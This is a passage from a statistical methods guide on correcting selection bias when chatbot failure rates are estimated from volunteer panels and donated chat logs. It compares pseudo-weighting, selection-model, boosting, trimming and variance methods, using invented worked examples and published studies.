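where $s$ is the share of people in one group, $r_1$ is that group's failure rate and $r_0$ is the other group's. For heavy use in the invented example, this is (70% − 30%) × (25% − 10%), or six points, which is the panel's whole error.

If either bracket is zero, weighting removes no bias. Suppose 80% of the panel but only half of all users work on a computer rather than a phone, and the chatbot fails equally often on both. Weighting on device would leave the estimate unchanged on average, but the uneven weights would reduce the precision of the 2,000 panel members to that of 1,280 equally weighted ones. A variable that predicts failures but not participation also corrects no bias, because the panel already has the right mix, but it does less harm and can improve precision. With several variables, the value of each depends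 on how much it adds to the others. If nearly all heavy users pay for a subscription and nearly all light users don't, an evaluator who already has frequency of use gains little from asking about subscriptions.

Seven variables seem worth considering for an AI evaluation. The reasons in the table are plausible guesses, which an evaluator can partly check by comparing failure rates within the panel.

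| Variable | Why it may predict taking part | Why it may predict failures | Where to find the population's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Keen users see more invitations | Heavy users may try harder tasks | Surveys, logs |
| Purpose | Technical sites attract programmers | Some subjects carry more risk | Surveys, logs |
| Subscription | Subscribers may be more interested in AI | Paid plans may offer different models | Logs |
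| Language | Recruiters often use only one language | Quality may differ between languages | Logs |
| Tenure | Some studies require a long history | Experienced users may write better prompts | Logs |
| Device | Donating may require a computer | The app may work differently on a phone | Logs |
| Expertise | Experts may enjoy testing a model | Experts may ask harder questions | Surveys, as confidence in using chatbots |

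Even a simple variable needs an exact definition. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, for example, defines a user's primary language as the one that appears in the largest number of their messages. A panel member who speaks Urdu at home and writes to ChatGPT in English would count as an English-language user under this definition, but could easily answer "Urdu" on a form.

There is fairly strong evidence that what people use an AI system for predicts whether they take part. In an earlier draft of their study of Clickworker members, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that programming was four to seven times as common in WildChat, whose users reached ChatGPT through a free research website, as among their own donors. The donors also differed from ChatGPT users in general. Technical help made up 5.5 percentage points less of their use than OpenAI's global average, and information-seeking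 4 points more. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between countries, since all the donors lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil or Pakistan.

Occupation may also belong among the shared variables. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that many of their donors are students and that a smaller share have salaried office jobs than among adults in general. They expect this to lower the share of conversations that are work-related and to shift those conversations toward job applications and clients.

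### Who donates chat logs

Most donation studies have no data on the people who refused. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because everyone took a survey before being asked for chats. The researchers used Prolific to recruit American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. Of the 1,131 who completed the survey for $4, 237 (21%) also donated chats for another $20. Donors had to install a browser extension and could choose which conversations to share.

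In a logistic regression, single people had about 49% higher odds of donating than others. Each additional unit on a scale of how much people told the chatbots about themselves was associated with 46% higher odds, and people who had used the site longer were also more likely to donate. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. Gender and using chatbots mainly for companionship made no clear difference.

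Each additional unit on a scale of how intensively people used the chatbots was associated with 43% lower odds of donating their chats, although the paper's text describes donors as more intensive users. The regression figures are clearly negative, but the contradiction matters for judging which way donated chats lean. If intensive users really are less likely to donate, evaluators can't assume that every opt-in sample contains too many of them, as is the case in the invented panel.

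Zhang and colleagues corrected for donation with a selection model named after the economist James Heckman. It has one equation for the chance of donating and another for the outcome, which in this case was well-being. The expected outcome among donors is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{donated}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}.$$

Here $x$ contains the predictors of well-being, $w$ contains the predictors of donating, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are their coefficients. The symbol $\sigma$ is the spread of the part of well-being that the predictors don't explain, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that part and the unexplained part of the decision to donate. The function $\phi$ gives the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and $\Phi$ gives the area under the curve to the left of that point, so $\lambda$ is large for people who seemed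 unlikely to donate. The analyst can estimate the last term separately to allow for selection on something that nobody measured, which pseudo-weights can't do.

In return, the model needs the unexplained parts to follow a normal distribution, and in practice it needs a variable that affects donating but not the outcome. The study has no such variable, because everything in its equation for donating (tenure, gender, age and relationship status) is also in its equation for well-being. The correction therefore depends on the exact curvature of $\lambda$. The equation for donating also leaves out intensity of use and self-disclosure, although both strongly predicted donation in the logistic regression. The correction is more careful than ignoring selection, but it is weak evidence that the results from the donated chats apply to the other 894 people. Because all 1,131 participants came from Prolific,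 it can at best recover the survey sample, not all users of Character.AI.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of chats, InVivoGPT, from 300 Prolific members in the United States and four European countries. The participants used their right under European data protection law to request their records from OpenAI. They received $2 for a survey, $5 for their conversations and a few dollars more for optional files. They supplied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. About 61% of the participants were men, only four were 65 or older, and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus.

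InVivoGPT required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This suited a study of how use changes over time, but it violates common support for an estimate about all users, because anyone with fewer conversations had no chance of taking part. The median donor in the Clickworker study had 60 conversations, so more than half of that panel would have been ineligible. An evaluator could still use InVivoGPT to describe established users by applying the same limits to the reference sample.

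Karnam and colleagues also show that matching two samples on amount of use isn't enough to make them alike. They found 837 WildChat users who met the same limits and compared 300 of them with the InVivoGPT participants. The WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the InVivoGPT participants. One likely reason is that WildChat recorded only conversations on its own site, while InVivoGPT contains histories from people's ordinary accounts.

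### Copying the questions into the intake form

Researchers can avoid mismatched wording by copying the reference survey's questions word for word into the form that panel members complete when they join. Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick their main use of the chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% of the same people used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbots in a few words. A panel that used one question and a reference survey that used the other would seem very different even if they contained the same people.

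The answer options must also match. PRISM recorded whether people used language models every day, every week or every month. Those groups match Pew's only for daily use, because a person who uses a chatbot once a week belongs in Pew's "less often" category. An evaluator who planned to use Pew's survey would therefore copy its five options, ask first whether the person uses chatbots at all, and show the purposes in random order, as Pew did. Participants should fill in the form before any test conversation, so that their experience in the study can't change their answers.

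If no existing survey covers the product, the evaluator can pay to add questions to a survey of a randomly recruited panel. At the usage rates Pew reports, a survey of about 5,000 adults would reach about 2,200 ChatGPT users but only 300 Claude users. A cooperative company could provide a better sample by sending the intake form to a random sample of its accounts, though it would have to account for people who don't reply.

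The form should also go to everyone who enrols, including those who later decline to donate their chats. The evaluator can then use the reference sample to estimate the chance of joining the panel, use the forms of donors and non-donors to estimate the chance of donating, and multiply the two.

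## Estimating the probability of taking part

When the intake forms are complete, the evaluator has two files with the same columns, one for the 2,000 panel members and one for the 1,000 users in the reference sample. Simple division was enough when the only column was light or heavy use, but Pew's five answers on frequency and nine yes/no questions on purpose can combine in 5 × 2⁹ = 2,560 ways. With only 2,000 panel members, many combinations would contain nobody. The evaluator therefore needs a model in which each answer raises or lowers the probability of joining. Statisticians have proposed several ways to fit such a model, and these methods don't always give the same result.

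### Stacking the samples

Write $\pi_i$ for the participation probability of user $i$, which is unknown, and $q_i$ for the probability that the reference sample includes that user. In the invented example, $q_i$ is 0.001 for everyone. The evaluator stacks the two files and marks each row with a 1 if it comes from the panel and a 0 if it comes from the reference sample. Among the rows for one kind of user, the expected number of panel rows is proportional to $\pi_i$ and the expected number of reference rows to $q_i$. The chance that such a row comes from the panel is therefore

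$$z_i = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + q_i}.$$

The odds, $z_i/(1-z_i)$, equal $\pi_i/q_i$, so

$$\pi_i = q_i \times \frac{z_i}{1-z_i}.$$

The evaluator can't observe $\pi_i$ but can estimate $z_i$, because every row in the stack is labeled as coming from the panel or the reference sample. The odds measure how much more common users like $i$ are on the panel than in the reference sample.

The stack for the invented chatbot has 1,300 rows for light users, 600 of them from the panel, so the odds that a row comes from the panel are 600/700, or 0.857. For heavy users, the odds are 1,400/300, or 4.67. Multiplying by 0.001 gives participation probabilities of 0.000857 and 0.00467. Their inverses are about 1,167 and 214, the same pseudo-weights as before.

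With many variables, the odds come from logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes:

$$\log\frac{z_i}{1-z_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots$$

Each $x$ is a shared variable, and each $\beta$ is a coefficient fitted to the marks. If heavy use is the only variable, $\beta_0$ is −0.154 and $\beta_1$ is 1.695, so the odds for heavy users are $e^{1.695}$, or 5.44, times those for light users.

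### Users who are in both samples

Elliott (2009, spelled "Elliot" in the journal) derived this relation from Bayes' rule, up to a constant factor, in *Combining Data from Probability and Non-Probability Samples Using Pseudo-Weights*. The version in Elliott and Valliant's review assumes that practically nobody is in both samples. Rafei, Flannagan and colleagues (2021) give a short derivation in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Big Data*. If nobody is in both samples, $\pi_i$ is $z_i$ times the chance of being in the stack, and $q_i$ is $1-z_i$ times the same chance. Dividing $\pi_i$ by $q_i$ cancels that unknown chance and leaves the odds, $z_i/(1-z_i)$.

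The assumption is harmless in the invented example, but it would be a poor one for a company with feedback from a fifth of its users and a large reference sample.

Beresovsky and colleagues prove that the relation holds for any amount of overlap between the two samples. Suppose there are two copies of the full list of a million users, with the panel drawn from the first copy and the reference sample from the second. A user in both samples then appears as two rows in the stack. An entry picked at random from the two million has a one-half chance of being in the first copy, so its chance of being a panel row is $\pi_i/2$. Its chance of being a reference row is likewise $q_i/2$. The two copies have no entries in common, so its chance of being in the stack is the sum, $(\pi_i+q_i)/2$. Dividing the first chance by this sum gives $\pi_i/(\pi_i+q_i)$, the chance that an entry in the stack is a panel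 row.

The proof still assumes that the two samples are independent among similar users. Under this assumption, Beresovsky and colleagues also show that the marks on different rows are almost independent. Even if both samples contained the whole population of $N$ users, the correlation between two marks would be only $-1/(2N-1)$. An evaluator can therefore fit the model as if every row were a separate person and use the usual criteria to choose between models.

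The evaluator should therefore leave duplicates in the stack. Suppose the invented panel had 200,000 members in the same proportions, so that 8.6% of light users and 46.7% of heavy users had joined. An evaluator who deleted panel members from the reference sample and then used the simple formula would get $\pi_i/(1-\pi_i)$ instead of $\pi_i$, which is 9.4% for light users and 87.5% for heavy users. The weighted panel would then represent only the users who did not join, 640,000 light and 160,000 heavy, and the estimated failure rate would be 13.0% instead of 14.5%. If evaluators can identify the duplicates and want to remove them, the correct relation is $z_i = \pi_i/(\pi_i+q_i-\pi_i q_i)$.

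### Fitting the model

A company that has the shared variables for every user doesn't need a reference sample. It can mark who joined and fit a logistic regression to all million users, by choosing the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood:

$$\ell = \sum_{\text{panel}} \log \pi_i + \sum_{\text{everyone else}} \log(1-\pi_i), \qquad \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots$$

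The log-likelihood is high when the model assigns high probabilities to people who joined and low ones to people who did not. An outside evaluator can compute the sum over users who joined, but not the sum over the rest, which requires data on users who did not join. The reference sample can stand in for them because each member represents $w_i = 1/q_i$ users. *Estimating Propensities of Selection for Big Datasets via Data Integration* (Ang, Clark and colleagues, 2025) presents several methods for this side by side.

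Valliant and Dever shrink the reference weights until they add up to the number of users outside the panel. If the panel has $n$ members and the original weights add up to $\hat N$, the evaluator maximises

$$\sum_{\text{panel}} \log \pi_i + \sum_{\text{reference}} w_i\,\frac{\hat N - n}{\hat N}\,\log(1-\pi_i).$$

This is a weighted logistic regression, which any statistics package can fit.

Chen, Li and Wu, in 2020, first rewrote the sum over everyone else as a sum over all users minus a sum over the panel, and only then brought in the reference sample:

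$$\sum_{\text{panel}} \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \sum_{\text{reference}} w_i \log(1-\pi_i).$$

Statisticians call this a pseudo-likelihood, because a sample estimate replaces part of the true likelihood. At the solution, the model's predicted number of panel members in each category equals the actual number. Rafei and colleagues point out that standard logistic regression routines don't produce this solution, so the evaluator needs a program that solves the equations directly.

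A year later, Wang, Valliant and Li proposed the adjusted logistic propensity method, which stacks the panel on the entire population instead of the reference sample. In that stack every user is certain to appear in the second part, so $q_i$ is 1 and $z_i$ is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+1)$. The evaluator uses the weighted reference sample to represent the population, fits an ordinary weighted logistic regression for $z_i$ by maximising

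$$\sum_{\text{panel}} \log z_i + \sum_{\text{reference}} w_i \log(1-z_i),$$

and then converts the result with $\pi_i = z_i/(1-z_i)$.

This conversion can produce probabilities above one, because a logistic model for $z_i$ makes the logarithm of $\pi_i$ a linear function of the predictors, which has no upper limit. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's occasional users and 40% of its regular users give feedback. Fitted to these two groups, this model multiplies the probability by four at each step up in usage, so it predicts 160% for the most frequent users. A logistic model for $\pi_i$ itself multiplies the odds by six at each step, from 1/9 to 2/3 to 4, and predicts 80%. Elliott and Valliant's method can fail in the same way, because it also fits a logistic model for $z_i$ (without weights) and then multiplies the odds by $q_i$.

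Implicit logistic regression, which Beresovsky introduced in 2019, avoids the problem by fitting $\pi_i$ in one step. The evaluator maximises

$$\sum_{\text{panel}} \log z_i + \sum_{\text{reference}} \log(1-z_i), \qquad z_i = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+q_i},$$

with a logistic model for $\pi_i$ inside the formula for $z_i$. The reference weights don't multiply anything here, since the formula already contains $q_i$. Beresovsky and colleagues also made a one-step version of the adjusted logistic propensity method, which they call pseudo-ILR.

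| Method | Needs $q_i$ for panel members | Can give probabilities above one | Fits with standard logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valliant and Dever | No | No | Yes, with weights |
| Chen, Li and Wu | No | No | No |
| Adjusted logistic propensity | No | Yes | Yes, with weights |
| Pseudo-ILR | No | No | No |
| Elliott and Valliant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implicit logistic regression | Yes | No | No |

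Two of the methods require the probability that each panel member would be drawn for the reference sample. This is easy to find if the company based the selection probabilities on its account records, because it can look up each panel member's account. It is harder with a survey like Pew's, where the weights also reflect who responded. A Prolific member has no Pew weight, so the evaluator has to predict one from the shared variables. Elliot and Rafei and colleagues recommend beta regression, a model for numbers between zero and one. The other methods skip this step, but they can't use the panel members' $q_i$ even when the evaluator has them.

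### Where the methods disagree

In the invented example, the reference weights are all 1,000 and the model has a separate probability for light and heavy users. Chen, Li and Wu's method then estimates the probability for light users as 600/(700 × 1,000), and the adjusted logistic propensity method arrives at the same fraction as an odds. Implicit logistic regression solves

$$1{,}300 \times \frac{0.001}{0.001+\pi} = 700,$$

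which again gives 0.000857. Only Valliant and Dever's method differs slightly, with pseudo-weights of about 1,165 and 215 and a failure rate of 14.51%.

The small discrepancy grows with the size of the panel. Valliant and Dever's scaling shrinks all the reference weights by the same factor, as if the panel had taken the same proportion of light and heavy users out of the population. With the panel of 200,000, the method estimates that 38% of users are heavy and that the chatbot fails 15.7% of all users. Ang and colleagues correct this for evaluators who can identify which reference members are also on the panel, either by matching account numbers or by asking. They drop those people from the second sum and leave the other weights unchanged, which in this example brings the estimate back to 14.5%. A method by Kim and Wang uses the overlap in place of the panel file, estimating participation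 from the reference sample alone by looking at which of its members joined. This would not work in the original example, where only two people are in both samples.

Unequal reference weights can also make the methods' estimates differ. Suppose the company samples 1 in 600 of its English-language accounts and 1 in 3,000 of the others, heavy users are split evenly between the two groups, and language has no effect on joining. On average, the reference sample would contain 250 heavy users from the English-language group and 50 from the other group, but by chance it contains 60 from the other group. Each of the ten extra people has a weight of 3,000, so Chen, Li and Wu's method estimates 330,000 heavy users when there are 300,000. Implicit logistic regression estimates 312,000, because it treats the ten people as ten extra rows among 1,710.

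In Chen, Li and Wu's method, one reference member's influence on the fit is proportional to $\pi_i/q_i$, which can be arbitrarily large. In implicit logistic regression, it depends on $(\pi_i/q_i)/(1+\pi_i/q_i)$, which never exceeds one, so a few people with large weights can distort the fit less. This matters most when the reference sample is small and contains few of the kinds of people who make up most of the panel.

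The protection depends on the model being right. Suppose language does affect joining, so that 1,000 of the 1,400 heavy users on the panel have English-language accounts, but the evaluator leaves language out of the model. Even if the reference sample has exactly the expected 250 and 50, implicit logistic regression estimates 238,000 heavy users, while Chen, Li and Wu's method still gives 300,000. An evaluator who uses the implicit method should therefore include in the model every variable the company used to decide whom to sample.

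The methods also give different answers when the model is too simple for the data. Suppose the light users consist of 400,000 monthly and 300,000 weekly users, and the panel has 500 monthly, 100 weekly and 1,400 heavy users. A model with a separate probability for each group would still give 14.5% under every method except Valliant and Dever's, which would again be very slightly off. But an evaluator might instead code the groups as 0, 1 and 2 and fit a single slope. The modeled probability of joining would then have to change by roughly the same factor at each step, even though weekly users were the least likely to join.

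| Method, with a single slope (invented data) | Weekly users after weighting | Heavy users after weighting | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Li and Wu | 5% | 32% | 14.8% |
| Implicit logistic regression | 6% | 39% | 15.9% |
| Calibration | 6% | 42% | 16.3% |
| True values | 30% | 30% | 14.5% |

Calibration, which Chen and colleagues describe as an alternative to the pseudo-likelihood, sets the coefficients so that the weighted panel matches the population total for each variable in the model. It needs only those totals, so an outsider who has published statistics but no individual records can use it. In this example, it matches the average usage code exactly but still gets the share of heavy users badly wrong. A different pattern of joining could reverse the order of the three methods in the table.

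Comparing the weighted panel with the reference sample would reveal the problem, because weekly users make up 30% of the weighted panel and about 5% of the reference sample. Elliot found such a check useful in a simulation that combined the two kinds of sample to estimate the effect of an exposure on an injury, where the true effect was about 1. The typical error was 0.16 with a good participation model and 0.48 with a badly specified one, which was worse than the 0.20 from the probability sample alone. The bad model could be detected from the average of the shared variable, which was 0.55 in the probability sample, 0.36 in the volunteers weighted with the good model and −0.14 in those weighted with the bad one.

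### Simulated comparisons

Beresovsky and colleagues compared implicit logistic regression, pseudo-ILR and Chen, Li and Wu's method on artificial populations. Each unit had one shared variable, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an outcome that rose with it. The true average outcome was 1, but the unweighted panel average would have been almost twice that because units with high values were more likely to join the panel. The reference sample favoured either the same kinds of unit as the panel (high overlap) or the opposite kinds (low overlap). The researchers drew both samples 1,000 times for each combination of sample sizes and calculated the root mean squared error, which measures how far the estimate typically is from the truth.

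Each group of three numbers in the table gives the error for implicit logistic regression, pseudo-ILR, and Chen, Li and Wu's method, in that order.

| Panel (share of population) | Reference sample (share of population) | Error with high overlap | Error with low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (1%) | 600 (1%) | 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.13, 0.22, 0.26 |
| 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) | 0.33, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.32, 0.54, 0.68 |
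| 600 (10%) | 600 (10%) | 0.12, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.23 |
| 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 0.27, 0.29, 0.33 | 0.29, 0.37, 0.64 |
| 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) | 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.37 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 0.14, 0.17, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.60 |

The choice of method made little difference when the samples overlapped well and the reference sample was large. It mattered most in the last row, which resembles a large collection of donated chats with a small survey for comparison. In that row, with low overlap, Chen, Li and Wu's method overcorrected for the bias from volunteering, giving an average estimate of 0.75. Pseudo-ILR averaged 0.96 and implicit logistic regression 1.01. When the panel was small and the reference sample large, all three methods had similar errors because having only 100 volunteers limited the precision.

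The researchers also tried using the whole population of 1,000 as the reference sample, with about half of it on the panel. Chen, Li and Wu's formula is then the exact likelihood, and it estimated the effect of the shared variable on joining more precisely than the alternatives (a standard error of 0.09, against 0.11). But it was no better at estimating the average outcome, which is what an evaluator would want to know.

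The simulation's conditions were favourable to implicit logistic regression. The method had the correct $q_i$ for every panel member, which the other two methods do not use, and its model had the right form and variable. An evaluator who had to predict $q_i$ from a survey's weights would probably gain less from it. A reference sample drawn with equal probabilities falls between the high-overlap and low-overlap cases.

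Estimated probabilities above one may have little effect on the final estimates. In the same simulations, the original adjusted logistic propensity method overestimated participation for the units most likely to join, but its estimates of the average outcome were similar to those of pseudo-ILR. These units get small weights, so errors in their probabilities change the average little. Beresovsky and colleagues caution that this result could be specific to their set-up.

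### Trees and boosting

Logistic regression captures curves and interactions only if the evaluator adds them to the model. If subscribers join the panel readily when they use the chatbot for programming but not when they use it for companionship, a model with only separate terms for subscription and purpose will miss the pattern. Machine-learning methods can detect such patterns without the evaluator specifying them.

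A classification tree splits the users into two groups by their answer to one question, then splits each group again, and gives everyone in a final group the same participation probability. Researchers at Statistics Canada used Chen, Li and Wu's formula to choose the splits. In their version, a group's probability is the number of panel members in it divided by the sum of its reference weights. In *Comparison of Recent Techniques of Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples*, Gershunskaya, Beresovsky and Savitsky (2025) proposed using the formula from implicit logistic regression instead.

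One test of the idea used a single split in a population of 1,000, where half the units joined with a probability of 80% and the other half with a probability of 20%. The unweighted average was too low by 0.48. With a reference sample of 100, the bias was −0.13 under Chen, Li and Wu's formula and 0.01 under the implicit formula. With a reference sample of 500, the biases were −0.05 and 0.001. The test covers one split rather than a full tree, and few chatbot panels would attract even 20% of any group. The final groups in a full tree may also contain very few people from one of the samples.

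Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the previous ones. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, added it to a two-step method that Li had published the year before. The first step estimates the odds $z_i/(1-z_i)$ by comparing the panel with the unweighted reference sample. The second estimates $q_i$ by comparing the unweighted reference sample with the weighted one, which represents the population. Multiplying the two gives the participation probability, as in Elliott and Valliant's method. For light users of the invented chatbot, the first step gives 600/700 and the second gives 700/700,000.

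Liu and colleagues used boosting for the first step and logistic regression for the second. They chose the number of trees, their depth and the size of each correction to make the weighted panel resemble the reference sample as closely as possible. They compared four methods on artificial populations of 50,000 with seven shared variables. They drew a panel and a reference sample of 1,500 each. The outcome was a yes/no variable with a true rate of about 17%. The logistic models included every variable and every interaction between two variables, but no terms for curved relationships.

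The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors in the paper, for three of its eight scenarios. The one-step method is the adjusted logistic propensity method.

| How joining depends on the variables | One-step logistic | Two-step logistic | One-step boosted | Two-step boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines only | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Moderate curves, no interactions | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
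| Strong curves and complex interactions | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In these tests, boosting increased the error by about half a point when the logistic model was right and reduced it by up to two points in the two-step version when the logistic model was wrong. The logistic two-step method had smaller errors than the boosted one in the four simplest scenarios, although the paper describes the boosted method as consistently better. Using two steps helped in all eight scenarios, with or without boosting, because it keeps the large reference weights out of the first comparison.

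Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real data. They treated the 20,050 adults in an American health survey as volunteers, ignoring the survey's design, and used another official survey of 19,738 adults as the reference. Both surveys were linked to death records, so the researchers could compare estimated death rates over 15 years. The boosted two-step method came closest to the reference survey for most causes of death, but every method had large errors for deaths from diabetes, possibly because the model lacked an important predictor. This test is easier than one with a real opt-in panel, because statisticians had chosen the people treated as volunteers by a known random procedure.

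The software for these steps is free. Liu and colleagues used three R packages: `gbm` to fit the trees, `twang` to check the match between the samples, and `survey` to calculate the weighted averages. Rafei and colleagues published R code for a related method that uses Bayesian additive regression trees, which combine many small trees and also indicate how uncertain the predictions are. Their approach predicts $q_i$ separately, so an evaluator can replace the trees with any program that sorts rows into two classes.

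Boosting needs a reasonable amount of data and may fit chance patterns. For a panel of 2,000 and a reference sample of 1,000, it seems sensible to start with a logistic model that includes the most plausible interactions, and to try boosting if the weighted panel still differs from the reference sample.

### Pseudo empirical likelihood

All of these methods end with a pseudo-weight for each panel member. Pseudo empirical likelihood, which Chen and colleagues adapted to volunteer samples, starts from those weights and adjusts them to satisfy further conditions. The evaluator gives each panel member a share $s_i$ of the total weight and maximises

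$$\sum_{\text{panel}} \tilde d_i \log s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\text{panel}} s_i = 1,$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the member's pseudo-weight divided by the sum of all pseudo-weights. With no other condition, the best choice is $s_i = \tilde d_i$, and the estimate is the ordinary weighted average.

The method becomes useful when the evaluator knows something else about the population. If the company has published the percentage of users who pay for a subscription, the evaluator can require the weighted panel to match it. The method then finds the shares that meet this requirement while staying close to the original pseudo-weights. The shares are always positive, so an estimated failure rate can't fall below zero or rise above 100%. The margin of error also stays within these limits, which is an advantage for rare failures.

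Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated population with a true rate of 10%, using 200 volunteers and a reference sample of 200. When the participation model was correct, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate in 93% to 94% of the simulations, compared with 91% for intervals from the usual normal approximation. When the researchers left one of the three shared variables out of the participation model, those figures fell to 53% to 55% for the new method and 63% for the usual one. The omitted variable strongly affected both joining and the outcome, and leaving it out lowered the figures far more than the choice of interval did.

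## Computing the estimate and its uncertainty

Once every panel member has a pseudo-weight, the evaluator can calculate the failure rate as a weighted mean:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{\text{panel}} w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{\text{panel}} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the pseudo-weight of member $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that member's conversation failed and 0 if it didn't. For the invented chatbot, the estimate is 145,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 14.5%.

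In this example the weights add up to the number of users, but usually they don't. Suppose the evaluator knew the true participation probabilities, and 660 light users joined instead of the expected 600, with 66 failures. The weighted failures would come to 152,000 and the weights to 1,070,000. Dividing the weighted failures by the true one million users gives 15.2%, while dividing by the sum of the weights gives 14.2%, which is closer to the truth. The extra members raise both the numerator and the sum of the weights, so part of the error cancels. Dividing by one million can even give an impossible result. If every conversation had failed, the estimated failure rate would be 107%. Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2025) cite Wu's argument that dividing by the sum of the weights works better even when the population size is known, in *nonprobsvy*, their guide to an R package for volunteer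 samples.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce precision because a few people count for a lot. A common approximation for the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

For the invented panel, this gives an effective sample size of about 1,135, so the panel has to be 1.76 times as large as a random sample with the same precision. *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* (2021) found a similar ratio, with a weighted convenience sample needing up to 1.6 times as many people.

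The formula assumes that the outcome is unrelated to the weights. In the invented example, the light users have the large weights but fail less often, so their results vary less, and the panel is actually about as precise as 1,370 random users. The effective size also depends on the estimand. For the average over conversations, it is about 1,890, because heavy users have most of the conversations and make up most of the panel.

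### Trimming extreme weights

Suppose 100,000 of the light users open the chatbot only occasionally, and 10 of them join the panel. The chatbot fails 40% of these occasional users and 5% of other light users, so the rate for all light users is still 10%. Each occasional user on the panel has a weight of 10,000, so one failed conversation among them moves the estimate by a percentage point. The effective sample size drops from 1,135 to about 600.

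Analysts often respond by trimming, which means capping the largest weights. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a genetics paper, describes a common rule that sets the largest 1% of weights to the 99th percentile. On this panel, that rule would cut the weight of occasional users from 10,000 to 1,017, the same weight as other light users.

| Cap on the weights (invented data) | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
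|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 7,000 | 13.7% | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 13.2% | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,017 (99th percentile) | 12.0% | 0.7 points | 2.6 points |

The table leaves out error from the reference sample. A mild cap on the weights improves the estimate slightly, but a severe one makes it worse because it brings back part of the selection bias the weights were meant to remove. Choosing a cap by standard error alone would favor the most severe one.

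A larger panel reduces the standard error but not the bias from trimming. With ten times as many members, the typical error would be 0.9 points if the 7,000 cap were scaled up proportionally, and 0.5 points without a cap. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* reports the same pattern in simulations of treatment effects. Light truncation of extreme probabilities never reduced efficiency. Heavier truncation helped in many small samples, but in some larger ones it caused bias that increased the total error. An evaluator who can recruit more occasional users should do that rather than trim. Otherwise, it is sensible to choose the cap before seeing the failure rates and to report the estimate with and without it.

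### Sources of uncertainty

The estimate would change with a different draw of volunteers or a different reference sample. Beresovsky and colleagues divide its variance into a component from who joins the panel, a component from estimating the participation model, and a covariance between the two. The component from estimating the model depends on both samples.

With two groups, the calculation is short:

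$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{0.7^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{600} + \frac{0.3^2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{1{,}400} + \frac{(0.25-0.10)^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{1{,}000}$$

The first two terms reflect chance variation in the failure rates of light and heavy panel members. The last reflects chance variation in the reference sample's share of heavy users, which matters only because the two groups have different failure rates. The terms add up to 0.0000903, and the square root gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 12.6% to 16.4%.

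If the reference sample had only 100 users, the last term would be ten times as large and the standard error would be 1.15 points. Recruiting more volunteers would not reduce the standard error below 0.69 points, because that part comes from the reference sample.

The formula has no separate term for random variation in the panel's mix of light and heavy users, because the fitted weights correct for it. If too many light users happen to join, their estimated participation probability rises and their weights fall, which would not happen with weights fixed in advance.

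### Treating the weights as known

Standard survey software can calculate a standard error for a weighted mean, but it treats the weights as fixed. For the invented panel, the resulting standard error is 0.94 points regardless of the size of the reference sample. The last column of the table shows interval coverage, the share of repeated samples whose interval contains the true value.

| Panel | Reference sample | Standard error with weights treated as known | Correct standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval with weights treated as known |
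|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | All users | 0.94 | 0.92 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 89% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 56% |

The shortcut does little harm when the reference sample is large relative to the panel, but it makes the intervals far too short when a large panel is weighted with a small reference sample. In the last row, most of the error comes from the reference sample. *Functional Calibration under Non-Probability Survey Sampling* (2022) therefore makes the opposite simplification and ignores the panel's variability when the panel is much larger than the reference sample.

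Treating estimated weights as known does not always make intervals too short. In causal inference research, *Propensity Score Weighting Analysis of Survival Outcomes Using Pseudo-observations* (2021) found that doing so overstates the variance in comparisons of medical treatments. The top row of the table shows the same pattern, because fitted weights remove chance imbalances and no outside sample adds error. *Causal Inference With Survey Data*, which uses outside reference samples, found that estimating participation increases the variance. In the invented example, the two effects cancel when the reference sample has 2,000 users.

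### Resampling both samples

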